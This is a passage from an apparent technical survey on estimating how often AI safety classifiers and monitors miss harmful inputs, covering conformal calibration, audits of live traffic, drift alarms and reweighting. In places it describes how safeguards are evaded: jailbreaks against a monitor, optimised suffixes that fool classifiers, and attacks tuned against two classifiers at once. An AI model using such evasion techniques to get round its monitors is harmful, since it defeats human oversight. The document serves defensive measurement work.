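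Including a source in training did not ensure a low miss rate either. The selected probe was trained on conversations that gradually turn malicious and still missed 26.3% of them. It was never trained on long inputs, yet it missed only 3.0% of attacks in them. The researchers had designed it to handle long inputs by using the highest average score over any short stretch of text. The ordinary attention probe averages over the whole input, so a short request has little effect on the score when it is surrounded by hundreds of thousands of words of code.

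A classifier can have a low miss rate on every source because it flags too much. One of the other probes missed at most 8.4% of any kind of attack, but it also flagged 44% of long harmless inputs. Any test that holds out a source should also report false alarms, preferably on harmless inputs that are as unfamiliar to the classifier as the held-out source.

### Transfer of conformal thresholds

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* includes a test of thresholds set by conformal calibration. The researchers wanted to stop attackers from changing the arguments of an AI agent's tool calls, such as the recipient of a payment. They set a separate threshold for each role an argument can play. For recipient-type arguments, they aimed for at most 2% to be both altered by an attacker and let through. This is not a miss rate, because the denominator includes arguments that no attacker altered.

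The researchers held out each of four sets of tools in turn, calibrated on the other three, and tested on the held-out set, using six language models. With a separate threshold for each argument role, the method stayed within the target in all 24 combinations. With one conformal threshold for all roles, it did so in 12. The single threshold blocked or changed 39% of legitimate arguments and the separate thresholds 42%, so greater strictness explains little of the difference. Calibrating each role separately probably helped because a recipient in a banking tool resembles a recipient in a messaging tool more than it resembles the text of a message.

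The same researchers also tested a fixed threshold on new kinds of attack, with an attacker who picked the least detectable of several successful prompts. The threshold missed 10% of successfully altered recipient-type arguments when the attack came from a known family, and between 21% and 44% when it came from an unseen one.

The measured distance between sources predicted such failures poorly. When the researchers gradually added noise to the scores, the correlation between total variation distance and violations of the target was 0.19 for a single fixed threshold and 0.10 for a fixed threshold per role, so distance explained about 4% and 1% of the variation in violations. One reason may be that total variation ignores where the scores change. The researchers still suggest using the measured distance to decide when to recalibrate, which seems unwise with correlations this weak.

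Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, reports worse results, though for a different task. Language models extracted names from text or answered factual questions, and Kotte used a confidence threshold to choose which outputs to release. The target was an average error of at most 10% among released outputs. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, the error exceeded the target in 14 of 16 runs. Adjusting the threshold as errors came in did not reduce that number. When calibration and test data came from the same dataset, only 1 of 409 certified thresholds gave an error above its target.

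The contrast exaggerates the effect of changing datasets. The models made errors on 40% to 84% of the new inputs, so any method would have had to withhold at least a third of the outputs to reach the 10% target, and over four-fifths in the worst case. For tasks like these, Kotte could certify almost nothing at that target even without a change of dataset. The 14 failures therefore reflect hard tasks as well as unfamiliar data, and they don't measure a failure rate for safety classifiers.

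### Coverage and realism in synthetic examples

Synthetic examples can differ from real ones because some kinds are missing or because those present are unconvincing. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, separates these two problems. The experiments trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instructions. Four language models wrote the training examples, and Checkervarty tested the probes on 14 existing or specially built datasets, each representing one kind of conversation.

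To measure coverage, Checkervarty trained a probe on one kind of conversation and tested it on the other kinds, first with synthetic examples and then with examples from the same sources as the test datasets. These are the median ROC areas:

| What the probe detects | Synthetic examples | Examples from the test datasets' sources |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.75 |
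| Replies that follow instructions | 0.80 | 0.59 |

For all three, synthetic kinds resembled each other more than they resembled the kinds they were meant to imitate. A developer who leaves out one synthetic kind at a time will therefore tend to underestimate the effect of a missing kind. Checkervarty found the same pattern when training on all but one kind. For harmful replies, the remaining synthetic kinds provided 90% of the improvement from the full set, but the remaining kinds from the datasets' own sources provided only 76%.

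Coverage also accounted for most of the difference in how many examples a probe needed. The median probe reached half of its eventual improvement with 164 synthetic examples for instruction-following and 22 for the other two. Poor transfer between kinds explained 79% of that difference on a logarithmic scale.

Realism mattered even when Checkervarty trained and tested on the same kind of conversation. Examples from the dataset's own source gave an ROC area of 0.99 to 1.00, while synthetic examples gave only 0.84 to 0.96, and adding more synthetic examples did not close the gap. Better prompts sometimes helped, raising the ROC area on a dataset by up to 0.23 when a language model wrote the generation prompts after seeing samples from that dataset. Automated red-teaming improved the instruction-following probe by 0.12 over its starting point but the harmful-reply probe by less than 0.01, and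 it never beat the best ordinary synthetic set.

These experiments varied the training data and measured the area under the ROC curve, so they don't show how far off a certified miss rate would be. They suggest that a developer who has listed every kind of harmful input and generated hundreds of examples of each could still have a poor calibration set. Researchers built many of the comparison examples from templates or edited pairs of replies, and none came from deployment traffic, so real conversations could differ from both the comparison examples and the generated ones.

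### Between curated sources and deployment

The distance between curated sources does not determine their distance from real attacks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Similarity in meaning averaged 0.19 among prompts within the benchmarks and about 0.055 between benchmark prompts and user queries. A comparison based on word counts gave almost the same result. By other measures, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the user queries.

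Kaur warns that the queries are a sample of ordinary use, so they can't be used to measure the distance to real attacks. A good attack benchmark should be far from ordinary use. The miss rate depends only on harmful inputs, which are probably a small part of those 9,089 queries, so even a perfect match with them would have little value. According to Kaur, there is no large public collection of real attack traffic for the relevant comparison.

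Curated sources may differ less from one another than they do from deployment data. Developers of public datasets borrow one another's templates and draw on the same published jailbreaks, and none of these datasets contains an attacker's new method. Fomin notes that holding out one dataset understates the problem when the datasets share a method.

But it could also be larger. Public datasets differ in format and purpose in ways that one operator's traffic may not. For example, a chatbot that can't use tools will never receive an InjecAgent prompt, so a classifier's failure on InjecAgent is irrelevant to it. Much of the difference between two datasets may also come from punctuation, message layout or a shared introduction. If an operator formatted its calibration examples and its traffic in the same way, they wouldn't differ in these respects.

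If real attacks were a mixture of the five kinds tested, the selected Gemini probe's miss rate would be between 2.4% and 42.5%. That range is too wide for a certificate, but the results show the operator that the share of attacks resembling the stories matters most.

A stronger conclusion requires assuming that real traffic is exchangeable with the curated sources, so that its miss rate is equally likely to take any rank among theirs. With Fomin's six malicious datasets, the chance that real attacks have a higher miss rate than all six would be about one in seven. (The figure is approximate because each dataset had its own classifier.) Reducing that chance to 5% would take 19 sources, however many prompts each contained. The assumption is doubtful because real attacks come from people who choose what to send after seeing what the classifier blocks, not from researchers assembling a benchmark.

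## What happens on live traffic, and how are missed cases found there?

On live traffic, a classifier's false alarms are much easier to find than its misses. Reviewers read the conversations it flags and notice the harmless ones, but the harmful ones it misses are among the many conversations that nobody reads.

Anthropic's nuclear classifier, for example, was already running on a limited amount of Claude traffic in August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Secrecy and privacy constraints had restricted Anthropic to testing it on synthetic prompts, of which there were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Anthropic gives its accuracy over all the prompts as 96.2%, which implies that about 73%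 were harmful and roughly 80 were harmless. No false alarms among 80 harmless prompts is compatible with a false-alarm rate of nearly 4%.

When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier falsely flagged some live conversations that were only about those events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. That tool can't find harmful conversations that the classifier missed, because it only receives flagged ones.

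Anthropic describes one case to show that the classifier also catches harmful content in deployment. Its red-teamers, who did not know the classifier was on, were sending deliberately concerning prompts as part of routine testing, and the classifier flagged the prompts. This is better evidence than a test on prompts written for the classifier, since the red-teamers could not have adapted their prompts to it. But Anthropic does not say how many prompts they sent or how many got through, and even a full count would give a miss rate only for red-team prompts.

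Anthropic also says that the classifier performed well on real conversations, which it found more complex and surprising than the synthetic ones. It does not report checking unflagged conversations for misses. The live miss rate is therefore unknown from the published evidence, and could be lower than 5.2% or several times higher.

### Detection rates that developers publish

Other developers' published miss rates also come from curated examples. xAI uses an input filter to block requests for restricted biological and chemical knowledge. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the filter missed 3% of biology requests and 0% of chemistry requests. When the requests came with a prompt injection, it missed 20% in biology and 12% in chemistry. If a tenth of real biology requests contained such an injection and the rest resembled the plain ones, the live miss rate for biology would be 4.7%.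 If half did, it would be 11.5%. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) says that the filter refuses almost all direct requests, which are easier to catch.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor. Fast classifiers pick out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model decides whether to block them. On OpenAI's test set, the whole system missed 5.2% of high-risk biology cases and 19.4% of high-risk cybersecurity cases. The set combines borderline or plausibly high-risk cases derived from production traffic, conversations from the company's investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour not yet seen in production.

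| Classifier | Harmful test examples | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, nuclear weapons | Synthetic prompts | 5.2% |
| xAI, biology | Plain requests | 3% |
| xAI, biology | Requests with a prompt injection | 20% |
| xAI, chemistry | Plain requests | 0% |
| xAI, chemistry | Requests with a prompt injection | 12% |
| OpenAI, biology | Production-derived, investigated and synthetic cases | 5.2% |
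| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Production-derived, investigated and synthetic cases | 19.4% |

OpenAI's set is probably closer to live traffic than a purely synthetic one. But a person or system had to detect its production cases first, so verification bias may make the miss rate look too low. Including borderline cases has the opposite effect, and it is hard to say which is larger.

A fixed test set also can't show what happens after attackers find a new jailbreak. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in several rounds. In every round it found, often within hours, cybersecurity jailbreaks that worked across many forbidden requests. Its testers could see the monitor's reasoning and verdicts, which real attackers can't. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. If one of these spread among real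 attackers, the live miss rate could rise sharply while the rate on the test set stayed at 19.4%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) extends the company's earlier warning about unrepresentative error rates to a set of adversarial prompts. OpenAI generated these prompts by attacking older models, so those models do badly on them, and the scores don't show how the models behave in ordinary use.

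OpenAI estimates some rates of unsafe replies on representative traffic before it releases a model. It takes past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, has the new model generate a new final reply to each, and labels the replies automatically. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this predicted that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would violate the harassment policy. When OpenAI simulated the previous model in the same way, the predicted rates typically differed from the actual ones by a factor of 1.2. However, these rates measure the model instead of the classifier, and they are shares of all replies, while a miss rate is a share of harmful examples only.

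Cunningham and colleagues' system refused 0.05% of production traffic, and they tested its resistance to attack separately, in 1,700 hours of red-teaming. The refusal rate on live traffic sets an upper limit on false alarms, because a system that refuses 0.05% of inputs can't wrongly refuse more than that. It sets no such limit on misses, so someone has to look for them among the inputs that the classifier let through.

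### Twenty thousand conversations with a mental-health chatbot

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited live traffic on Ash, a mental-health support chatbot, for conversations about suicide and self-harm. Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash, led the study and employs four of the six authors.

Ash has two safeguards. Slingshot trained the conversational model to recognise signs of risk and offer crisis resources, such as a suicide hotline. A separate classifier reads the user's messages and displays a banner with crisis resources if it detects a risk. Slingshot trained this classifier on real usage instead of examples invented by developers, so source mismatch should affect it less than most classifiers.

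The researchers randomly sampled conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. A language model judged each conversation four times. If it flagged a conversation that the classifier had not, two psychologists reviewed the conversation, and a third settled disagreements. In September, one flag in four runs was enough for a review. This created more work than the psychologists could sustain, so in December the researchers required three flags.

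| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Conversations that the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, also detected by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Of these, sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Misses that the clinicians confirmed | 45 | 35 |

Across both months, the classifier detected 456 of the conversations that the judge flagged and missed 80 that clinicians confirmed as true cases. Its miss rate among the true cases that the judge flagged was therefore at least 80/536, or about 15%. The rate could be higher because clinicians did not review the 456 detected conversations. If a third of those were false alarms, the miss rate would be 21%.

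A smaller random sample suggests that the classifier's miss rate was higher still. Clinicians reviewed 600 of the 20,000 conversations without seeing the judge's or the classifier's verdicts, and found six true cases, or 1%. At that rate the 20,000 conversations would contain about 200 true cases, and the classifier missed at least 80 of them, or 40%. This estimate is uncertain because it is based on only six cases. The 95% confidence interval extends to about 430 true cases, in which case the classifier missed at least 19%. The same sample also suggests that many of the 456 were false alarms, since only 6 of the 11 conversations the judge flagged in it were true cases.

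The users were much better protected than these figures imply, because the conversational model gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 cases that the classifier missed. The other three cases involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user mentioned "SH" ambiguously at the end of the conversation.

Stamatis and colleagues also describe a user who invented a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and colours for how strong the urge was. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages, but the conversational model recognised the code and gave crisis resources. A red team or a synthetic generator would be very unlikely to produce that code, although it might produce others.

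In all six true cases from the random sample, the conversational model gave crisis resources. From this the researchers calculate the paper's headline figure for the whole system, an upper limit of 0.50% on the "end-to-end false-negative rate". They use the rule of three: if something never happens in n independent trials, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Here n is 600, so the 0.50% is a share of all conversations, not just of true cases, and most of those conversations had nothing to do with suicide or self-harm. If 1% of conversations are true cases, the system could fail in half of them and still be within the limit.

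The system missed none of the six true cases, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 46%, using the same kind of interval that the paper gives for the judge, or 39% using the one-sided convention behind the rule of three. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that their figure is not an estimate of recall, the share of true cases that the system catches. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate was below 5%, they would have needed 59 true cases with no misses. At a prevalence of 1%, that means reviewing about 5,900 random conversations instead of 600.

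The sample also leaves out people who did not agree to share their data. For a mental-health chatbot, those users may be more distressed or less trusting than the users who agreed. The problem is probably worse for weapons or cyberattacks, because somebody planning a crime has a reason not to opt in.

### Random review of unflagged conversations

Reviewing a random sample of the conversations the classifier did not flag requires the fewest assumptions, but it is very inefficient when misses are rare. Suppose an operator receives 1,000 harmful conversations in a month and the classifier flags 950 of them. The miss rate is 5%, and the 50 missed conversations are among a million unflagged ones.

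A random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations contains 0.5 misses on average, and about 61% of such samples contain none. By the rule of three, finding none shows only that there are fewer than about 300 misses in the million. With 950 detected cases, the miss rate could still be as high as 24%. Reviewers would have to read 200,000 conversations to find ten misses on average. At one minute each, one person would need more than a year and a half of full-time work.

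The audit is also sensitive to reviewers' rare mistakes. If they wrongly call one harmless conversation in 10,000 harmful, the audit's estimate will average 150 misses instead of 50, and the miss rate will appear to be nearly 14%. A second review of every apparent miss corrects most of these errors with little work, because there are so few to check. Harmful conversations that the reviewers overlook are much harder to correct for. If they recognise only half, the estimate falls from 50 misses to 25, and the miss rate appears to be 2.6%.

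The operator also has to check whether the flagged conversations were harmful. If only 475 of the 950 were, 50 misses would mean a miss rate of 9.5% instead of 5%. Flagged conversations are few and often worth reading anyway, so this part of the audit is relatively easy.

### Sampling by score

Reviewers find more misses per hour if they concentrate on conversations that look suspicious. In September, clinicians reviewed 276 conversations that the judge had flagged and confirmed 45 misses, or about one in six. In December, with the stricter rule, they confirmed 35 in 68, or about half. In the random sample, they had to read 100 conversations to find one true case, missed or not.

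An operator can also use the classifier's score to choose which unflagged conversations to review. Suppose 20,000 of the million unflagged conversations score just below the threshold and contain 40 of the 50 misses, while the other 980,000 contain 10. If reviewers read 5,000 from each group, they will find about ten misses near the threshold and usually none among the lower-scoring conversations.

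To estimate the total number of misses, the operator must weight each miss by the number of conversations it represents. A miss found near the threshold counts as 4, because the reviewers read a quarter of that group, and a miss found in the low-scoring group counts as 196. The estimate is correct on average as long as every unflagged conversation had a known, nonzero chance of being selected.

In a single audit, however, the estimate can be far from the truth. About 95% of the time, the reviewers find no misses in the low-scoring group, and the estimate averages 40 misses instead of 50. The rest of the time, one low-scoring miss adds 196 to the estimate. The standard deviation is still lower than with a random sample of the same size, at about 45 misses instead of 71.

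But this design gives a weaker upper limit than simple random review. With no misses in 5,000 low-scoring conversations, the rule of three allows for up to 588 misses in that group. If the other group contains 40 misses, the miss rate could be as high as 40%, compared with 24% after 10,000 random reviews without a miss. Sampling by score is better for finding examples of misses, which the operator might later use for calibration, but it is a poor way to rule out a large number of harmful conversations with very low scores.

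If reviewers see only the conversations that another model flags, the rest have no chance of selection, and no weighting can correct for this. Stamatis and colleagues needed their random sample of 600 for this reason. The judge caught all six true cases in the sample, but with so few cases, it could still have been missing up to 46% of true cases overall.

### Estimates from two detectors

An operator can also estimate how many misses remain undiscovered by comparing the classifier with another way of detecting harmful conversations, such as a different model, user complaints or an investigation team. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They catch, mark and release some fish, then check what share of a later catch is marked.

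Suppose that the other detector finds 80 conversations in the same month that reviewers confirm are harmful, and the classifier had flagged 76 of them. If these 80 are typical of all harmful conversations, the classifier misses 4/80, or 5%. The 950 harmful conversations it flagged are then 95% of the total, so there were about 1,000, of which it missed about 50. On that assumption, the estimate is right even though the other detector found only 8% of the harmful conversations. This method takes much less reviewing than reading 200,000 random conversations, but the sample is small, and 4 out of 80 is compatible with a miss rate between 1.4% and 12.3%.

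A more serious problem is the assumption that the two detectors err independently, meaning that the other detector is as likely to find a harmful conversation the classifier missed as one it caught. In practice, most detectors find blatant requests more easily than veiled ones. Suppose the other detector finds 8% of the conversations the classifier caught, but only 2% of those it missed. The 4 misses it found then represent 200 misses out of 1,150 harmful conversations, so the classifier's true miss rate is 17%. The counts of 80 and 76 are consistent with a miss rate of either 5% or 17%.

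In general, if the other detector is r times as likely to find a case that the classifier caught as one that it missed, the true odds of a miss are r times the odds among the cases that the detector found. In the example, those odds are 4 to 76, so with r = 4 the true odds are 16 to 76, which gives the 17% miss rate. The uncorrected estimate is too high if r is below 1, as it would be for an investigation team that specialises in the classifier's known weaknesses.

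An r of 4 is realistic. OpenAI reports that its monitor caught 74.9% of cybersecurity cases from the prompt, 79.8% from the model's reply and 80.6% overall. If the overall figure counts a case as caught when either check flags it, and all three figures refer to the same cases, then 74.1% of cases were caught by both checks. The reply check therefore caught 99% of the cases that the prompt check caught, but only 23% of those that the prompt check missed, so r is 4.4.

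OpenAI knows which of its test cases are harmful, so these figures show how wrong the two-detector estimate would have been:

| Subject | Miss rate of the prompt check, estimated from cases that the reply check caught | Actual miss rate of the prompt check on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 7.9% | 12.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 7.1% | 25.1% |

These two checks miss many of the same cases, which is unsurprising because they belong to the same monitor. An operator should choose a detector that works as differently from the classifier as possible. If the classifier is a language model, a linear probe like the one Cunningham and colleagues tested would probably be a better choice than another language model. User complaints may be even more independent of the classifier, but only for harms that a victim notices.

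A second classifier can be especially useful for finding misses when an attack was designed to evade the first. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested 49 harmful prompts with suffixes that a program had optimised until one classifier scored them as safe. Llama Guard flagged 37 of the 49, and a third classifier flagged 94%. But when an attacker with full access optimised prompts against two similar classifiers at once, both scores fell below 0.5 on 11 of 20 prompts. Operators who rely on a second classifier to find misses should therefore keep attackers from seeing its verdicts.

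### Alarms for drifting scores

Unlike all these methods, a drift monitor doesn't need people to label conversations, because it only tracks whether the distribution of the classifier's scores is changing. Leong tested one on four safety classifiers. The monitor compared the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a reference set from earlier traffic, and raised an alarm if the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two grew too large.

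Each test stream consisted of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. In 86.8% of 800 runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without the change. With the shorter window, it detected the change after about 40 prompts on average. In the remaining runs, it raised an alarm before the change or on the unchanged stream, but it never missed a change.

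The alarm does not necessarily mean that a classifier has stopped working. Leong points out that this was a test of a constructed change in scores, "not of accuracy degradation". Traffic went from entirely harmless to mostly harmful in a single step. Even a classifier with a miss rate of zero would have set off the alarm, because the new prompts would have scored much higher than the earlier ones.

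The reverse error is more dangerous. Missed harmful inputs have low scores, as nearly all harmless inputs do. Leong streamed 22 harmful prompts with suffixes that had made one classifier score them as safe. The monitor for that classifier failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs. When the attack succeeded, the scores looked like those of ordinary traffic.

Real harmful inputs are also too rare to change the overall score distribution much. If 0.05% of messages are harmful and the classifier goes from catching all of them to missing all of them, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the old and new scores is at most 0.0005. Two random samples of 100 scores from the same traffic will be about 0.19 or more apart in one comparison out of twenty. Distinguishing a distance of 0.0005 from chance would take about 15 million scores per sample. In Leong's simulations, the monitor reliably raised an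 alarm only when about 20% of traffic had changed. Methods that add up small deviations over time could detect a change in 4% of traffic, but that is still 80 times the share of harmful messages in this example.

By contrast, harmless changes can easily set off the alarm. Leong first set the monitor's threshold on benign prompts from one source, where it gave false alarms 4.3% of the time. The rate rose to 23.4% on a mixture that also contained code, creative writing and longer conversations. A surge of interest in nuclear weapons after events in the Middle East could have the same effect on a nuclear classifier, even if its miss rate stayed the same.

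An operator can still use a drift alarm to decide when to review more conversations, but reviewers have to label some of them to learn whether the miss rate has risen. Leong notes that a fall in a classifier's accuracy from 95% to 80% produces no signal until true labels arrive.

One cause of misses can be detected without labels. Some monitors are language models that reason before they give a score, and if the operator sets their output limit too low, they reach it before scoring and return nothing. Software may then record a default score, which hides the failure. With a limit of 16 tokens (short pieces of text), three reasoning models returned no valid score for any of 100 inputs. One of them, OpenAI's o3, needed about 46 tokens to score half of a set of simple harmless prompts, but 117 to score half of a set of harmful prompts with optimised suffixes. A limit that works for ordinary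 traffic could therefore fail on attacks. An operator can detect this failure by counting empty responses, and can avoid the misses by flagging every input that produces one.

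## Can the threshold be corrected without real harmful examples?

A developer without real harmful examples can still correct the threshold, but only by making assumptions about what those examples are like. One approach, reweighting, gives more weight to the kinds of curated example that are too rare in the calibration set. The other lowers the threshold enough to allow for the worst mismatch between curated and real examples that the developer thinks possible. Reweighting usually causes fewer false alarms, but it requires much more knowledge of real harmful traffic.

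Correcting the threshold without real harmful examples requires some assumption about how they differ from the red-team and synthetic ones. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) cites a proof that predictions guaranteed to hold under an unknown shift must be uninformative. The equivalent for a safety classifier is to flag everything.

### Weighting the calibration examples

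If some kind of harmful input is three times as common in real traffic as in the calibration source, each calibration example of that kind should count three times. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into weighted conformal prediction. The weight of an input x is its likelihood ratio, w(x) = P(x)/Q(x). For a target miss rate α, the rule works like this:

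1. Calculate the weight of each calibration example and of the new input.
2. Add up all the weights, including the new input's.
3. Sort the calibration examples by score.
4. Set the threshold at the highest calibration score for which the examples scoring lower, together with the new input, have at most a share α of the total weight.

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary rule, and the proof is nearly the same. In the ordinary proof, if we know the n+1 inputs but not which one is new, each is equally likely to be the new one. With weights, each input's chance of being new is proportional to its weight. Multiplying all the weights by the same number changes nothing, so the developer only needs to know them up to a constant factor.

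Tibshirani and colleagues tested the rule on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, after resampling the test data to make some conditions more common. Prediction intervals meant to miss 10% of the values missed 17.8% without weights and 9.2% with the true weights.

Nobody can calculate the probability of every possible prompt, so a developer would probably assign weights by category. Suppose a calibration set has 100 requests for help with chemical weapons and 100 for help with cyberattacks, but real harmful traffic is 10% chemical and 90% cyber. The weights are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for chemical requests and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for cyber requests.

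Suppose also that the lowest of the 200 scores belongs to a chemical request and the next nine belong to cyber requests. For a 5% miss rate, the ordinary rule sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score, which misses one chemical request and eight cyber requests. In the real mix, the miss rate is about 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 8% = 7.3%.

The weighted rule is stricter. For a new cyber request, the total weight is 201.8, and 5% of that is 10.09. Subtracting the new request's own weight of 1.8 leaves 8.29 for the calibration examples below the threshold. The five lowest-scoring examples together weigh 7.4 and the six lowest weigh 9.2, so the threshold is the sixth-lowest score. A new chemical request weighs less, so its threshold is the seventh-lowest score. The developer can use the lower threshold for all requests.

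Unequal weights make the threshold less stable, because a few examples have most of the influence. Tibshirani and colleagues measure this with the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 200²/328, or about 122, so the threshold is about as stable as one set using 122 equally weighted examples.

The loss can be much worse. If only five of the 200 examples came from a category that makes up half of real harmful traffic, each of those five would have a weight of 20, and the effective sample size would be about 20. A new input from that category would have more than 5% of the total weight, so the rule would flag every input from that category.

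Category weights correct only the mix of categories. Statisticians call a change in this mix label shift, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* credits Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) with the weighted method for correcting it. The method assumes that real cyber requests score like the red team's cyber requests. If the real ones are more subtle, the threshold will still be too high, even with exactly the right mix.

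### Why unlabelled traffic doesn't give the weights

The usual way to correct a threshold uses unlabelled traffic, which operators have plenty of. A model is trained to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs, and its probabilities are converted into likelihood ratios. This is enough in many applications, but it works if every deployment input belongs to the population of interest. For a miss rate, that population is only the harmful messages, which may be 0.05% of all messages.

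A model that learns to tell red-team prompts from ordinary traffic will therefore mostly learn how harmful prompts differ from harmless ones. The highest weights will go to the red-team prompts that look most like harmless messages, whether or not real attackers send anything similar.

Weighting harmful examples to match the topic mix of all traffic can make the calibration worse. If 1% of all messages are about chemistry and 9% are about computer security, the mix of the two topics is 10/90. But if 0.5% of the chemistry messages and 0.05% of the security messages are harmful, the mix among harmful messages is 53/47. For a calibration set split evenly between the two topics, the correct weights are then close to 1, while matching the traffic would give weights of 0.2 and 1.8.

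In theory, the threshold can be corrected without real harmful examples if the text alone determines whether a message is harmful. No harmless message would then share its exact text with a harmful one, so the frequency of a harmful text in all traffic would give its correct weight, up to a constant. But nobody can estimate the frequencies of exact texts. The estimate has to pool similar texts, and most texts similar to a harmful one are harmless.

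The developer therefore needs another source for the mix. The conversations that the classifier flags under-represent the types of request it misses most often. If it catches 95% of chemical requests and only 60% of cyber requests, a true mix of 10% chemical and 90% cyber will appear as 15% and 85% among flagged conversations. User reports, investigations and other companies' accounts of misuse also have selection biases, and expert estimates may be little better than guesses. Labelling a random sample of traffic would give a much better answer, but it would also identify real harmful examples.

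### How well do estimated weights work?

A rough mix may still be good enough. Lou and Luo prove that, with high probability over the calibration set, the true error rate is at most

α + Δ_w × Δ_s + Δ_shift + η.

Δ_w is the average absolute error in the weights. Δ_s is half the largest difference in error rate between any two kinds of input, across all thresholds. Δ_shift accounts for inputs of the same kind behaving differently in deployment, and η accounts for random sampling error.

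Suppose there are two categories. If the developer's mix is wrong by 20 percentage points and the categories' miss rates never differ by more than 20 points, the mistake adds at most 4 points (20% of 20) to the overall miss rate. If the classifier is equally good at both categories, the mix doesn't matter.

Lou and Luo also developed a stricter rule, which chooses a threshold that has a 95% probability of meeting the target if the weights are right. They tested it on tasks where the error rate was supposed to stay below 10%, with weights estimated from unlabelled data. The table gives the share of trials in which the true error rate was above the target:

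| Task | Methods that ignore the shift | Ordinary weighted rule | Lou and Luo's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated measurements | 85–92% | 43% | 5.0% |
| Wealth estimated from satellite images of new countries | 26–29% | 19% | 1.6% |
| Pictures of clothing, harder than those in calibration | 100% | 45% | 6.5% |

The ordinary weighted rule worked as designed. It guarantees only the average error over calibration sets, and that average was below 10% in all three tasks.

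The clothing test also shows that estimated weights can fail without warning. When the model that estimated the weights was given less information about each picture, the failure rate of Lou and Luo's rule rose from 6.5% to 28%. The effective sample size stayed at about 80% of the number of examples, so the usual diagnostic did not reveal the problem. Lou and Luo say that no statistic from unlabelled data can reveal Δ_shift and that the only way to check it is to collect labels.

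In another of their simulations, a rule that ignored the shift did worse with more data. It exceeded its target in all trials with 250 calibration examples but in 28% of trials with 10, because the small set happened to give a cautious threshold.

Correia and Louizos use unlabelled data differently, to set limits on the distribution of true labels' scores. An image classifier scores every possible label, so the true label's score must lie between the lowest and the highest. They then choose weights that minimise an upper bound on the coverage gap, averaged over all possible targets.

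When estimating a miss rate, we know each input's score but not whether the input is harmful, so the corresponding limits would allow any miss rate from 0 to 100%.

*PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) comes closest to studying a stream of prompts. Its method gave past prompts more weight the more they resembled the current one, and relied on recent prompts when nothing similar was available. It also adjusted its target after each response, depending on whether the response was riskier than the threshold allowed. Opoku and Banahene proved that these adjustments keep the long-run error rate near the target for any choice of weights. In tests on outputs from small language models, however, the weights gave no consistent advantage over a window of recent prompts.

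That kind of adjustment also requires feedback that a safety classifier seldom gets. Suppose the operator learns of every harmful input the classifier catches but only a tenth of those it misses. A rule that held the observed miss rate at 5% would then allow a true miss rate of about 34%.

### Calibrating at a stricter level

A developer who can't estimate the weights may still be willing to assume they are at most Γ. The expected true miss rate is then at most Γ times the certified one, so the developer can correct the threshold by calibrating at α/Γ.

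For a 5% miss rate and Γ = 5, the developer calibrates at 1%, which takes at least 99 examples. With 199 examples, the threshold drops from the tenth-lowest score to the second-lowest. For a 1% miss rate with the same Γ, the minimum is 499 examples.

A developer who doesn't know which inputs are under-represented can sometimes manage with only a slightly lower threshold. In the chemical and cyber example, the highest weight is 1.8, so the developer would calibrate at 2.8% and set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score, compared with the sixth-lowest under the weighted rule. But broad categories usually understate Γ, and a realistic value could be far above 1.8.

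Other methods limit the total difference between P and Q instead of the largest ratio. A common measure is an f-divergence, the average of f(P(x)/Q(x)) over inputs drawn from Q, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Setting f(z) = ½|z−1| gives the total variation distance, and f(z) = (z−1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared difference between the weights P(x)/Q(x) and 1.

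The developer chooses a radius, meaning the largest divergence to allow for, and works out the worst true miss rate that is compatible with each miss rate on the calibration source. The threshold then comes from the ordinary rule at whatever level makes the worst case equal to α. For a chi-squared radius r, a miss rate b on the calibration source can correspond to a true miss rate a as long as

(a − b)² ≤ r × b(1 − b).

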